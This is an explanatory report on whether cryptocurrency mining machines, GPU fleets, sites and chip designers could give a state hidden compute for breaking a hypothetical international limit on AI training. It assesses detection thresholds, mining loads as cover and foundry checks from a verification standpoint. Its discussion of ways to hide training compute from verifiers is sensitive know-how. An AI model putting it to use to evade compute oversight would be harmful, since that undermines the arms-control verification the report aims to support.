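# Cryptocurrency mining hardware and sites as a source of covert AI training compute

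## What does cryptocurrency mining have that a covert AI program could use?

Cryptocurrency mining means running computers to secure a digital currency, such as Bitcoin, in return for payment in that currency. Since 2009 it has grown from a hobby into an industry with its own chips, warehouses and electrical substations. Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, gave up mining in September 2022, which left millions of graphics cards without their main use. Bitcoin miners, whose margins have shrunk since 2024, now lease sites to AI companies. Training an AI model also takes programmable chips and a great deal of electricity, so former mining equipment and sites are relevant to AI arms control.

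If states agreed to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, a state that meant to cheat would need a covert program, meaning AI training hidden from the other parties. That program would need computing power that the others were not counting, and cryptocurrency mining is one place the state might look for it. No such agreement is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they concede that the political will for it is missing. Negotiators would still want to know beforehand whether anyone could enforce a limit.

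### Proof of work

A cryptocurrency keeps its record of payments on thousands of computers, with no bank in charge, so it needs a way to decide who may add the next entry. Bitcoin's record is a chain of blocks, each holding a batch of transactions and a fingerprint of the previous block. A hash function produces the fingerprint by turning an input of any length into an output of a fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, changing one character gives an entirely different one, and nobody has a practical way to work out the input from the output.

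Proof of work turns this into a contest. A miner assembles a block, adds an arbitrary number (the nonce), computes the hash and checks whether the result falls below a target. It almost never does, so the miner changes the nonce and tries again. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) likens the process to a lottery in which computing power buys the tickets. The first miner to find a winning hash sends the block to everyone else, who can check it almost instantly, and collects newly issued bitcoin (3.125 per block since 2024) plus the transaction fees. The software adjusts the target so that a block arrives about every ten minutes, however many machines take part.

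The hash rate is the number of guesses made per second. In early 2025 the Bitcoin network ran at close to 800 EH/s, or 800 quintillion guesses a second, which is about 480 sextillion guesses per block. The hash rate passed 1,000 EH/s late that year, according to *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), and then fell by about 8% in the first quarter of 2026.

The winning hash is useful only as proof that someone spent electricity. That expense protects the payment record, because anyone who wanted to rewrite old payments would have to redo the work for every later block. Cambridge Judge Business School estimated that gaining a majority of the hash rate would take about 1.74 million modern machines, costing $11 billion and drawing 6.1 GW. That is a continuous 3.5 kW per machine, so a 100 MW mine holds somewhat under 30,000 of them.

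On the same figures, a single machine working alone would win a block about once in 65 years, so most miners join a mining pool. The pool operator's server hands out portions of the guessing, collects the results and divides the winnings according to each member's work. The operator therefore knows how much hashing each member delivers, and a verifier (the states or international body checking an agreement) could ask for this information when an owner says that a site is a mine.

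### Proof of stake and the Merge

Ethereum also began with proof of work, in 2015, but its miners did much of their guessing on GPUs, the programmable chips on graphics cards. Its developers meanwhile prepared a replacement, proof of stake, that needs hardly any computation. A participant deposits 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and runs software that checks transactions. Every 12 seconds, a random draw selects one depositor to propose the next block, and others vote on whether it is valid. A depositor who cheats, for instance by proposing two blocks at once, loses part or all of the deposit. The deposit discourages cheating, as the electricity bill does in mining, so participants need little computing power. A normal laptop is enough, according to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page of the Ethereum project's documentation.

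Ethereum's developers ran a proof-of-stake chain beside the old one from December 2020 and joined the two on 15 September 2022, in what was called the Merge. *The Merge*, the project's own account, puts the cut in electricity use at about 99.95%, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Ethereum Merge* gives an independent estimate of 99.99% on the day itself. *Ethereum Blockchain Eliminates 99.99% of its Carbon Footprint Overnight* (2022), based on a study commissioned by the Ethereum software company Consensys, reports that annual use fell from nearly 23 million megawatt-hours to just over 2,600. Consensys had an interest in showing a large cut, but its figures agree with Cambridge's. They equate to a fall in average power draw from about 2.6 GW, the output of two or three large power stations, to about 0.3 MW. The graphics cards behind that load still worked after the switch,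 but there was no comparable use for them.

### What training a neural network demands

A neural network can be treated here as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it examples, measures the error in its output, calculates which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce that error (the gradient), adjusts them all, and repeats the process many times. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which involves multiplying pairs of numbers from two grids and adding up the products.

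The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods note from a research institute that keeps the standard public records of AI computation, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers takes a billion such pairs, or two billion FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second (FLOP/s), which depends on how many bits each number uses. Formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, and developers have been moving to shorter ones, as Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* notes. FP32 uses 32 bits and FP16 uses 16.

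Training a model takes memory and fast links between chips as well as speed, whereas mining needs little of either. Each guess in mining is independent, so a machine needs only a short string of data and doesn't have to exchange anything with the machine beside it. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes in FP16, while an Nvidia H100 holds 80, and training must also store gradients and other running totals. The developer therefore splits the model over many chips, which must swap partial results at every step and sit idle if the links are slow. Chip makers sell special connections for this reason. On the H100, Nvidia's NVLink carries roughly seven times as much data as PCIe 5.0, the ordinary connection inside a computer, according to the circuit-board vendor ALLPCB. *Transformative AI and Compute* warns that the FLOP/s on a datasheet is a peak that a real workload will not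 sustain.

AI training does not always require one tightly wired building, though. Wu reports that in early 2026 more than 70 independent operators jointly trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that matched commercially deployed open models on standard tests.

Training also needs steady power. A run can last for months, and the chips work in step, so interrupting some of them delays the rest. The resulting load is high and constant, day and night.

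Analysts compare fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, its 16-bit speed is used instead. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it overrates old graphics cards, which tend to be short of both.

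### Why a cheating state would look outside the AI chip supply

Proposals to limit AI training mostly rely on counting chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that advanced AI requires computing power, and that computing power is physical, bulky and measurable, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Chip production is also concentrated, since one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Verifiers could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data center and monitor their use there.

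In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that verifiers must check that declared computing is what its owners say it is, and must also establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider the second task harder. They expect satellite images and other methods to find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, as long as nobody is deliberately hiding them. Detection gets much worse below that size. Public sources tie only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to an owner, and they guess that on the order of a million would stay unaccounted for after a closer search.

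The amount of hidden computing that matters depends on the compute threshold, the level above which an agreement forbids or monitors training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give numbers: those by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The middle columns below show the hardware needed to reach each ban threshold in a 30-day run, assuming an H100 speed of 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16 and about 1 kW per chip, including its share of the building's power use.

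| Proposal | Training run forbidden above | H100s to reach that in 30 days, at peak speed | Power | Oversight of clusters begins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | about 390 | 0.4 MW | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | about 3,900 | 4 MW | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | about 390,000 | 390 MW | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | about 390,000 | 390 MW | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

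Real runs fall well short of peak speed, so the true hardware needs are perhaps two or three times larger, but the gap between the rows is still enormous. The largest training run publicly known by mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so a ban on runs above 10^27 would have allowed it. A ban on runs above 10^24 would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models that took four or five times that much. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation every year. They would also require monitoring of every run above 10^22 FLOP, and allow more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at peak speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to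 reach 10^24.

The low limit is harder to verify because a state could break it with a fraction of a megawatt, far below the size at which satellites help much. To break a limit of 10^27, it would have to hide something as large as a big industrial plant. What a covert program could use from mining therefore differs between the two limits.

### Sites, cover and chips

Mining sites already have grid connections (the substation, lines and contract that entitle a site to a stated amount of power), along with buildings and cooling equipment. Wu notes that new connections now take three to five years to obtain, so using a mining site could save years for a covert program that needs hundreds of megawatts. How much time it would save depends on what must change before a Bitcoin mine can house an AI cluster, and the best evidence on this is the conversions that mining companies have carried out publicly.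 A site provides no computing power of its own, so a state that used one would still have to obtain AI chips without being detected by the people counting them.

Mining also provides an innocent explanation for a large electricity load. An inspector with access to utility records would look for customers who draw a lot of power at a constant rate, as mines do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, with single sites of up to 500 MW, and conclude that the size of a load alone cannot identify an AI facility. Mining is an imperfect cover, however, because many miners switch off when the grid is short of power, which an AI cluster would be reluctant to do, and because in some countries mining is illegal and attracts the police. Whether the cover would work depends on how well hidden mines have avoided detection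 in practice and on how an AI cluster differs from a mine in ways other than electricity use.

Only the chips would add computing power from outside the tracked supply. Ethereum miners used graphics cards, which can run any program, including one that trains a neural network, and bought them as consumer goods years before any agreement. Verification analysts have mostly left such hardware out of their work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only chips made for AI. They leave to further research whether consumer GPUs could also be used to break a limit, though they expect training methods that tolerate slow connections to make this more likely over time. The size of this gap depends on how many of the cards still work, who has them, and how much training they could do together given their small memories and slow connections.

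Bitcoin mines, however, run on mining ASICs rather than graphics cards. These chips are built only to compute one hash function, and Wu is categorical that they cannot run AI.

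## Why can Bitcoin mining machines not train neural networks?

A Bitcoin ASIC takes in a block header and searches for a winning nonce, which it rarely finds. Its circuit computes only the SHA-256 function, and no part of that circuit is useful for training a neural network.

### What the chip computes

A Bitcoin block header is 80 bytes long. It holds a version number, a hash of the previous block, a hash of the transactions, the time, the target and, in the last four bytes, the nonce. The chip hashes the header with SHA-256, hashes the result and compares the second hash with the target.

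The definition of SHA-256 is in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US government's standards institute, which reissued it in 2015 without technical changes. The input first gets some padding, to bring its length to a multiple of 512 bits. A header has 640 bits, so it fills two chunks of 512. The function keeps eight 32-bit words, labelled a to h, and mixes each chunk into them over 64 rounds. A round computes two temporary words:

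T1 = h + Σ1(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K + W

T2 = Σ0(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

K is a constant for that round and W is a word from the chunk. Σ0 and Σ1 each combine three rotated copies of a word, where rotating means shifting the bits along and moving those that fall off one end to the other. Ch uses each bit of e to choose the matching bit of f or g, and Maj gives the majority value of three bits. The words then move along one place (a becomes b, b becomes c), except that the new e is d + T1 and the new a is T1 + T2. All sums drop any overflow beyond 32 bits.

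That makes seven additions per round. Calculating the later values of W takes another 144, and finishing the chunk takes eight more, so each chunk requires 600 additions. The header takes up two chunks, and the chip then hashes the header's fingerprint, which takes a third. But the nonce is in the header's second chunk, so a miner can process the first chunk once and reuse the result for billions of guesses. Each guess then requires processing two chunks, which takes 128 rounds and about 1,200 additions.

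Hashing needs very little memory, because a chunk in progress requires only the eight working words and the latest sixteen values of W, or 96 bytes. Each rotation moves bits by a fixed distance, so a chip can do it with wiring alone. Designers commonly lay out the rounds as a pipeline that takes in a new guess every clock cycle, then fit as many copies of the pipeline on the chip as they can.

Bitmain, the Chinese company that dominates the market, rates its water-cooled Antminer S23 Hyd at 580 TH/s for 5,510 watts and lists SHA-256 as its only algorithm. ASIC Miner Value's *Antminer S23 Hyd (580Th/s)* gives January 2026 as the release date. At 1,200 additions per guess, the machine does about 7×10^17 additions a second, some 700 times an H100's peak FLOP per second, for five or six times the power. It can be that fast because whole-number addition takes very little energy and chip area,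 and because each result travels only a very short distance to the next stage.

### What a training step needs

A language model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards. One training step on a batch of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) runs the text through the network, calculates the gradient and adjusts the weights, which make up most of the parameters. This takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, or 4×10^16 FLOP in total, which is about 42 seconds of work for an H100 at peak speed. The weights fill 14 GB in FP16. The chips read all of them to run the text and again to calculate the gradient, then write new values. The usual method of adjusting the weights also stores two running averages for each one. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

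Multiplying two FP16 numbers means multiplying their 11-bit fractions, adding their exponents and rounding the result. Adding them requires first shifting one fraction until the exponents match, by an amount that depends on the numbers. SHA-256 uses neither operation, nor the exponentials, divisions and square roots that networks use in places. Developers also change the order of operations from one model to the next. A GPU can follow any order because it reads its instructions from memory, but a mining ASIC's order is fixed in its circuit.

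| What training uses | Nvidia H100 | Antminer S23 Hyd |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying and adding numbers with fractions | about 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16 | none |
| Memory for weights | 80 GB | none (96 bytes per chunk in progress) |
| Link to other chips or machines | 900 GB/s (NVLink) | about 12 MB/s (100-megabit Ethernet) |
| Changeable program | yes | no |

The machine's slow network port would be enough to rule it out for training. Copying the 14 GB of weights through the port would take about 19 minutes, and chips that train a model together exchange data at every step.

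### Why firmware cannot fill the gap

A mining machine's software runs on a small control board, which fetches work from the pool, sends headers to the hash chips, sets their voltage and clock speed, and collects the winning nonces. At 580 TH/s, the machine tries all 4.3 billion nonce values in about seven microseconds, so the board has to keep supplying altered headers. New firmware can change how the board does these tasks, but it cannot add multipliers to the hash chips, which have none.

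The additions and logic operations inside a mining chip can't be used for other work, even though the chip does an enormous number of them and they are enough, in principle, to build any calculation, including multiplication. The chip has no instruction for adding two numbers and returning the sum. Its only varying input is the header, its only output is a nonce that met the target, and every intermediate sum stays inside the pipeline.

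MiningBoard's *Antminer S23 Hyd (580Th)*, a page on a mining-calculator site, states that the machine cannot be used for AI because it has no general-purpose cores. This is true of the hash chips, but the control board has a small general-purpose processor, which is about as useful for training as the one in a home router.

An S23 Hyd therefore has an AI throughput of zero FLOP/s, and combining many of them does not change this. A 100 MW site using all its power for these machines could run about 18,000, with a combined hash rate of 10.5 EH/s, but could not train even the smallest model. If the state could obtain them, the same power would run about 100,000 H100s, which at peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold among the proposed bans, in less than three hours.

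Old Bitcoin machines also don't become surplus AI hardware when mining stops being profitable. ASIC Miner Value's calculator shows the S23 Hyd earning $16.72 a day and using $13.22 of electricity, so a modest fall in the price of bitcoin would wipe out the profit. The owner could then switch the machine off, scrap it, or sell it to someone with cheaper power.

### Turning hash rate into FLOP

In 2013 press reports described the Bitcoin network as hundreds of times faster than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, using a rule of thumb that one hash equals about 12,700 FLOP. By that rule, a single 13.5 kg S23 Hyd would do 7.4×10^18 FLOP/s, as much as 7,400 H100s. The whole network, at 800 EH/s, would match ten billion H100s, about 500 times the number of AI chips ever produced by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. It would pass Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP in under two minutes.

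The rule for converting hashes to FLOP made some sense when it was first applied, because early miners used GPUs, which could have done a measurable number of FLOP in the time they spent on each hash. A Bitcoin ASIC can only compute hashes, so its hash rate has no equivalent in FLOP. If a verifier converted Bitcoin's hash rate anyway and added it to a country's declared AI computing, the total would be so large that a real hidden cluster would not show in it.

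### Ethereum's ASICs

Ethereum's developers tried to keep ASICs out with their mining algorithm, Ethash. Each guess required reading 64 pieces of 128 bytes, or 8 kilobytes in all, from unpredictable places in a data set that grew from 1 GB in 2015 to more than 5 GB by the Merge. Memory speed therefore limited how fast a machine could guess, and since graphics cards already had fast memory, a specialized chip had less to gain.

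Manufacturers still built ASICs for Ethereum. Bitmain announced its Antminer E3 in 2018, and its E9, which went on sale in the summer before the Merge, reached 2,400 MH/s on about 1,900 watts. Each guess reads 8 kilobytes, so the E9 reads nearly 20 terabytes a second, about six times what an H100 can read from its own memory. Memory speed often limits AI work, so Ethereum ASICs are a better candidate for reuse than Bitcoin machines.

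Ethereum ASICs cannot train neural networks either. Ethash combines the data it reads by exclusive-or (a comparison of bits) and by multiplication with one fixed number, 16,777,619. A circuit can do this with a few shifts and additions, so the chip needs no general multiplier and no arithmetic on fractions. Mining also only reads the data set, which the machine rebuilds every few days, while training rewrites its weights at every step. Like a Bitcoin ASIC, the chip cannot take a new program. After the Merge, owners of these machines could only move to smaller currencies with nearly the same algorithm, such as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who estimates the number of graphics cards from Ethereum's old hash rate has to subtract the ASICs' share first.

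### Designers and factories

Although mining machines cannot train neural networks, the companies that design their chips employ engineers who can take a chip from idea to production. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, accept these companies' orders even on the newest processes. *MicroBT KF1978E Whatsminer M56S++ Samsung SF3E Process Flow Analysis*, by TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, identifies a mining chip as the first known commercial device with gate-all-around transistors, a new design that Samsung introduced with its early 3-nanometre process. Mining chips suit a new process because they are small and repeat one circuit many times, so a defect ruins little silicon.

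Small firms can do this too. BGIN (2026), a mining-hardware company listed on Nasdaq, announced in March that its first Bitcoin chip, made on a 4-nanometre process, had worked on the first attempt. The chip had entered tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the foundry, about five months earlier. BGIN says this was its seventh success in a row since 2022. In May, BGIN (2026) began selling its design services to outside customers, starting with a batch of 3,000 mining machines for another cryptocurrency project.

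Some of these firms have reason to look for other work. Canaan, one of the older makers, earned $4.8 million from mining equipment in the third quarter of 2026, down 96% from a year before, according to The Block's *Canaan's Q3 revenue plunges 90% to $14.5 million* (2026). Intchains (2026), which makes machines for smaller cryptocurrencies, cut staff while finishing a new mining chip. It is considering acquisitions in AI but says that work is at an early stage.

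However, designing hash chips is poor preparation for much of what an AI chip needs, such as fast external memory, links to other chips, and software that turns a developer's model into instructions. As a result, the three best-known mining companies have a thin record in AI chips.

Bitmain, the leading maker of mining chips, had to design a separate chip to get into AI. IEEE Spectrum's *Bitcoin's Biggest Tech Player to Release AI Chips and Computers* describes this chip, the Sophon BM1680, which Bitmain began designing at the end of 2015 and launched in November 2017. Bitmain modelled it on Google's TPU, in which data flows in waves through a grid of arithmetic units, and said that it could both train and run neural networks. It did 2 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and typically drew 25 watts. About 500 of them would match one H100's peak speed on paper.

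Canaan made AI chips for small devices but gave up on them in June 2025. RTTNews' *Canaan to discontinue AI semiconductor business* reports that the unit brought in about $0.9 million in 2024 and took up nearly 15% of operating expenses. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Canaan (2026) describes itself as a company in "compute and energy infrastructure" and reports progress on two 1 GW power projects in Texas, so it now hopes to expand beyond mining through sites.

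MicroBT, the second-largest mining-machine maker after Bitmain, had no AI product by 2026, as far as public sources show. In an early 2025 interview recorded in Blockspace's *A sit down with MicroBT CEO Dr. Yang*, its founder, Zuoxing Yang, said that AI and mining chips compete for the same 3-nanometre factory capacity and that his designers could learn from AI chips as a pilot project. He also said that hardware for inference, meaning the running of trained models, uses "the same or similar chips" as mining. That is fair if he meant the manufacturing process, but the circuits are different. Kryptex's *Whatsminer* (2026), a mining pool's guide to the company's machines, describes MicroBT as making only SHA-256 hardware.

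### Sophgo

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, is the clearest link between the mining business and a hidden supply of AI chips. It shares a co-founder, Micree Zhan, with the mining company Bitmain. The two companies also share the Sophon name, which the US government lists as an alias of Sophgo. In October 2024 TSMC announced that it had stopped supplying Sophgo, after TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside Huawei's 910B AI processor, as Silicon UK reported. Huawei could not lawfully buy such chips because it was on the US Entity List, which names organizations that companies may not export to without a license. AJOT's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* reports that the chip matched one Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

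Tom's Hardware's *US gov't set to ban Huawei intermediary Sophgo over AI chip supplies* states outright that Sophgo ordered Huawei-designed dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) from TSMC and broke US export rules. The official notice is *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It added 16 entities in China and Singapore to the list, effective 16 January 2025, and half of them have Sophgo or Sophon in their names or aliases. The bureau said the entities had supported the development of advanced chips for China's weapons and surveillance, supplied Chinese public security bodies, and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". The notice did not mention TSMC or allege that Sophgo had placed orders for Huawei.

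Suppliers now need a license to sell these entities anything that US export law covers, including some goods made abroad, and the Bureau refuses applications by default. Bitmain was not on the list, and Blockspace saw no sign at the time that the action would extend to the company.

The physical evidence that TSMC-made dies reached Huawei's processor is hard to dispute. The case is less relevant to mining, because Sophgo designed its own AI chips and none of these accounts suggests that orders for mining chips served as cover. It matters to an agreement because a designer with an ordinary foundry account apparently got AI dies to a blacklisted company, and this came to light only when an outside laboratory opened a finished product. Other mining-chip designers have such accounts too, so a verifier who counted only the orders of known AI companies would miss theirs.

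The foundry is the place to check whether a chip is built for mining or for AI, because it receives the complete layout of every chip it makes. A small die that repeats one hash circuit looks nothing like a large AI die with wide connections to memory. On 15 January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a second rule alongside the listing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) lists better customer checks by foundries among its aims.

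## How many graphics cards did Ethereum mining use, and where did they go?

Ethereum miners did not register their equipment, so analysts have to estimate how many graphics cards they used from the network's hash rate and the speed of a typical card. That speed depended almost entirely on the card's memory because of how Ethash, Ethereum's mining algorithm, works.

### Why Ethash favored graphics cards

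For each guess, Ethash reads 8 kilobytes from unpredictable places in a data set of several gigabytes. According to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025), the card hashes the block header and nonce into a 128-byte string called the mix, which determines the first piece it reads. It then blends each piece into the mix to determine the next one.

A card therefore cannot fetch the pieces in advance. *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021) points out that the data set is also far too big for the small, fast cache on a processor chip, so every read goes to the card's main memory.

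Dividing a card's memory speed by the 8,192 bytes read per guess gives the most guesses it can make per second. The last column below shows the rates owners reported in Kryptex's *Overclocking Database* after tuning their cards.

| Card | Memory speed | Ceiling on Ethash | Best speed owners reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 580 | 256 GB/s | 31 MH/s | 33.5 MH/s |
| Nvidia RTX 3070 | 448 GB/s | 55 MH/s | 62 MH/s |
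| AMD RX 6900 XT | 512 GB/s | 63 MH/s | 66.5 MH/s |
| Nvidia RTX 3080 | 760 GB/s | 93 MH/s | 98.5 MH/s |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 936 GB/s | 114 MH/s | 125.7 MH/s |

The owners exceeded the ceiling by 6 to 13% because they ran the memory faster than its rated speed. The rest of the card mattered so little that the RTX 3070's owner cut its power limit to 60% and still gained speed (Kryptex lists the settings).

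The growth of Ethereum's mining data set gradually pushed out hardware with little memory. The Block's *Bitmain's marquee Ethereum miner will soon be obsolete* reported that this growth was about to make the Antminer E3 useless. By the Merge, nearly every card still mining had at least 6 GB of memory.

### Estimating the fleet

Analysts infer the hash rate from the time between blocks and the difficulty, which is the average number of guesses a new block takes. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik et al., 2023), a study from ETH Zurich, estimates it at 874 TH/s on 7 September 2022, eight days before the Merge. *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin* (Neumueller), an article from Cambridge, gives 906 TH/s for the following day. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the cards.

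If every miner had used an RTX 3090, at about 120 MH/s, the network would have needed 7 million cards. It would have needed 15 million at 60 MH/s, roughly the speed of an RTX 3070, and 29 million at 30 MH/s, roughly that of an RX 580. *Green NFTs* (2022), a study of emissions from digital art, used a slow card, AMD's RX 590 from 2018, as its typical miner. At that card's 27 MH/s, the network would have needed 32 million.

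The best evidence on the real mix is in *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021, revised after the Merge). Statistics published by HiveOS, a program miners use to manage their machines, show that 55% of its users' cards in November 2021 were Nvidia's and the rest were AMD's. The RTX 3070 made up 17% of the Nvidia cards, or about 9% of the total, and the RX 580 made up 33% of the AMD cards, or about 15% of the total. McDonald also looked at machine names in a mining pool, since some owners name a machine after its cards. He found a wide spread of old and new models, which rules out both ends of the range.

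In McDonald's set of more than 9,000 benchmarks from owners, the median card drew 109 watts. By the Merge, typical hardware in his benchmarks did 0.48 MH/s per watt, which implies 52 MH/s per card and 17 million cards. But people tend to benchmark new and popular models. When he weighted the benchmarks by the cards that HiveOS users had in November 2021, the efficiency was only 0.34 MH/s per watt, up from 0.23 in April 2020.

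In September 2022, Harper and Vera's *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* used data from their mining company, Luxor, to estimate the fleet's average efficiency at 2.55 joules per million guesses. That is 0.39 MH/s per watt, close to what extrapolating the HiveOS trend gives for that date. At the median draw of 109 watts per card, this implies 43 MH/s per card and 20 million cards. That is probably too many, because the fastest cards drew far more than the median; McDonald gives 280 watts for an RTX 3090.

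Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge* reports that about 38,000 of the Nvidia cards at HIVE Blockchain Technologies, a Canadian mining company, supplied 2.8 TH/s, or 74 MH/s each. This suggests an upper limit on the network's average speed per card, because these were professional models, which most small miners did not own. An average of about 50 MH/s fits all of this reasonably well.

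ASICs supplied part of the 874 TH/s, so their share has to be subtracted. Neumueller says only that miners used them "to some extent". In *ProgPoW Audit Delay Issue*, a thread on an Ethereum developers' forum, one participant guessed that ASICs' share was below 23%, because miners with that much of the hash rate had abstained in a vote on an anti-ASIC change. This is weak evidence, since people abstain for many reasons and the vote took place well before the Merge.

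Mining after the Merge gives a better limit on the ASICs' share of Ethereum's hash rate, because ASICs could move only to coins with nearly the same algorithm. According to a miner's tally quoted by DSHR's Blog, 15.7% of Ethereum's former hash rate was on such coins a month after the Merge. ASICs cost less to run than graphics cards, so their owners had more reason to keep mining. Unless many ASICs were switched off, they supplied less than 15.7% of the hash rate before the Merge, because graphics cards were mining those coins too.

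ASICs could plausibly have supplied a tenth of Ethereum's hashrate, which would have taken about 36,000 E9s or a larger number of older machines. That leaves about 790 TH/s for graphics cards, or 16 million cards at an average of 50 MH/s. The number of cards would be 20 million at 40 MH/s and 12 million at 65 MH/s.

Some of these cards were made only for mining. McDonald notes that Nvidia had reported $526 million in sales of such cards, and he estimates that they supplied 28 TH/s, or about 3% of the network in September 2022.

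The estimate covers only cards that were running just before the Merge. Kiffer and colleagues note that the hash rate was then 18.6% below its peak a few months earlier, so miners had already switched off machines producing about 200 TH/s. If nine tenths of that came from graphics cards, another three or four million cards had stopped, for a total of about 20 million. *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), a blog post, gives the same total but cites no source.

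### Checking the estimate against sales

Bitpro, which trades in used graphics cards, estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on cards over about a year and a half. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* (2022) divided this by $1,056, the average price of a desktop card in 2021, and got 14.2 million cards between October 2020 and March 2022. Manufacturers shipped 73.55 million desktop cards in that time, so miners took 19% of them, or about 10% of all separate graphics processors, including those in laptops. Kiffer and colleagues cite this as "at least 10%", but the article gives the figure only as a rough guess.

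The result depends on what miners paid per card. High-end cards sold for $1,358 on average in early 2021, and at that price $15 billion buys only 11 million. The fleet would then be 11 to 14 million recent purchases plus several million older cards, minus those retired by September. That fits an estimate of 16 million, but the check may not be independent, because Bitpro's head, Mark D'Aria, based a later valuation of the fleet on the hash rate and may have estimated the $15 billion the same way.

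Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market, gave a much lower estimate. Digital Trends' *25% of the GPUs sold in the first part of 2021* (2021) reports the firm's estimate that miners bought about 700,000 midrange and high-end cards in the first quarter of 2021. Six quarters at that rate would total 4.2 million. The firm compared the number of cards sold per PC with the usual trend and assigned the excess to miners. This method undercounts miners' purchases in a shortage, because a miner who buys a card that a gamer wanted does not raise total sales.

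*How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* (Harper, 2022) reports that Luxor valued the whole fleet at $7.19 billion. Spread over 16 million cards, that is about $450 each. *A look at the trends driving down GPU prices* (The Block, 2022) reports that Bitpro's average price for more than 40 used models was $453 in April 2022. Prices kept falling after that, which would point to more than 16 million cards, or better ones.

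Harper also equates the $7.19 billion with 30% of the GPU market, but that percentage means little because he compares cards accumulated over several years with a single year's sales. D'Aria put the fleet at $10 billion to $20 billion in The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022). The gap between the two valuations looks like the difference between used and new prices. According to McDonald, Hut 8, another Canadian miner, paid $30 million in 2021 for 1.6 TH/s of new cards. At that rate, the whole network would have cost about $16 billion.

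### Mining other coins

After the Merge, miners could easily switch their cards to smaller currencies whose algorithms also suit GPUs, chiefly Ethereum Classic, Ergo and Ravencoin, along with EthereumPoW, a continuation of the old Ethereum chain. Bitcoin was not a realistic choice, since Neumueller estimates that an RTX 3090 would need about two weeks to earn one cent's worth of it.

Kiffer and colleagues tracked how much of Ethereum's hash rate moved to these coins. A guess takes more work in some algorithms than in others, so they had to convert the hash rates before adding them up. They looked up how fast 12 popular cards ran each coin's algorithm and divided each speed by the same card's speed on Ethash. The median ratio was 1 for Ethereum Classic, 1.94 for Ergo and 0.48 for Ravencoin.

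Ergo's hash rate, for example, rose by 123 TH/s between 7 and 15 September, which is equivalent to 64 TH/s on Ethash after dividing by 1.94. To get a lower bound, Kiffer and colleagues instead divided by the highest ratio of any card, which for Ergo was the RTX 3060 Ti's 2.45. This gives 50 TH/s and assumes that every new miner used the card best suited to Ergo.

Across the 20 coins with a visible jump, hash rate rose by at least 358 TH/s, or 41% of Ethereum's hash rate. With the median ratios, the increase was 48%. Ethereum Classic took more than 60% of it. These figures were measured at the peak of a brief rush. Kiffer and colleagues put Ethereum Classic at 308 TH/s on the day of the Merge, whereas Neumueller put it at 201 TH/s.

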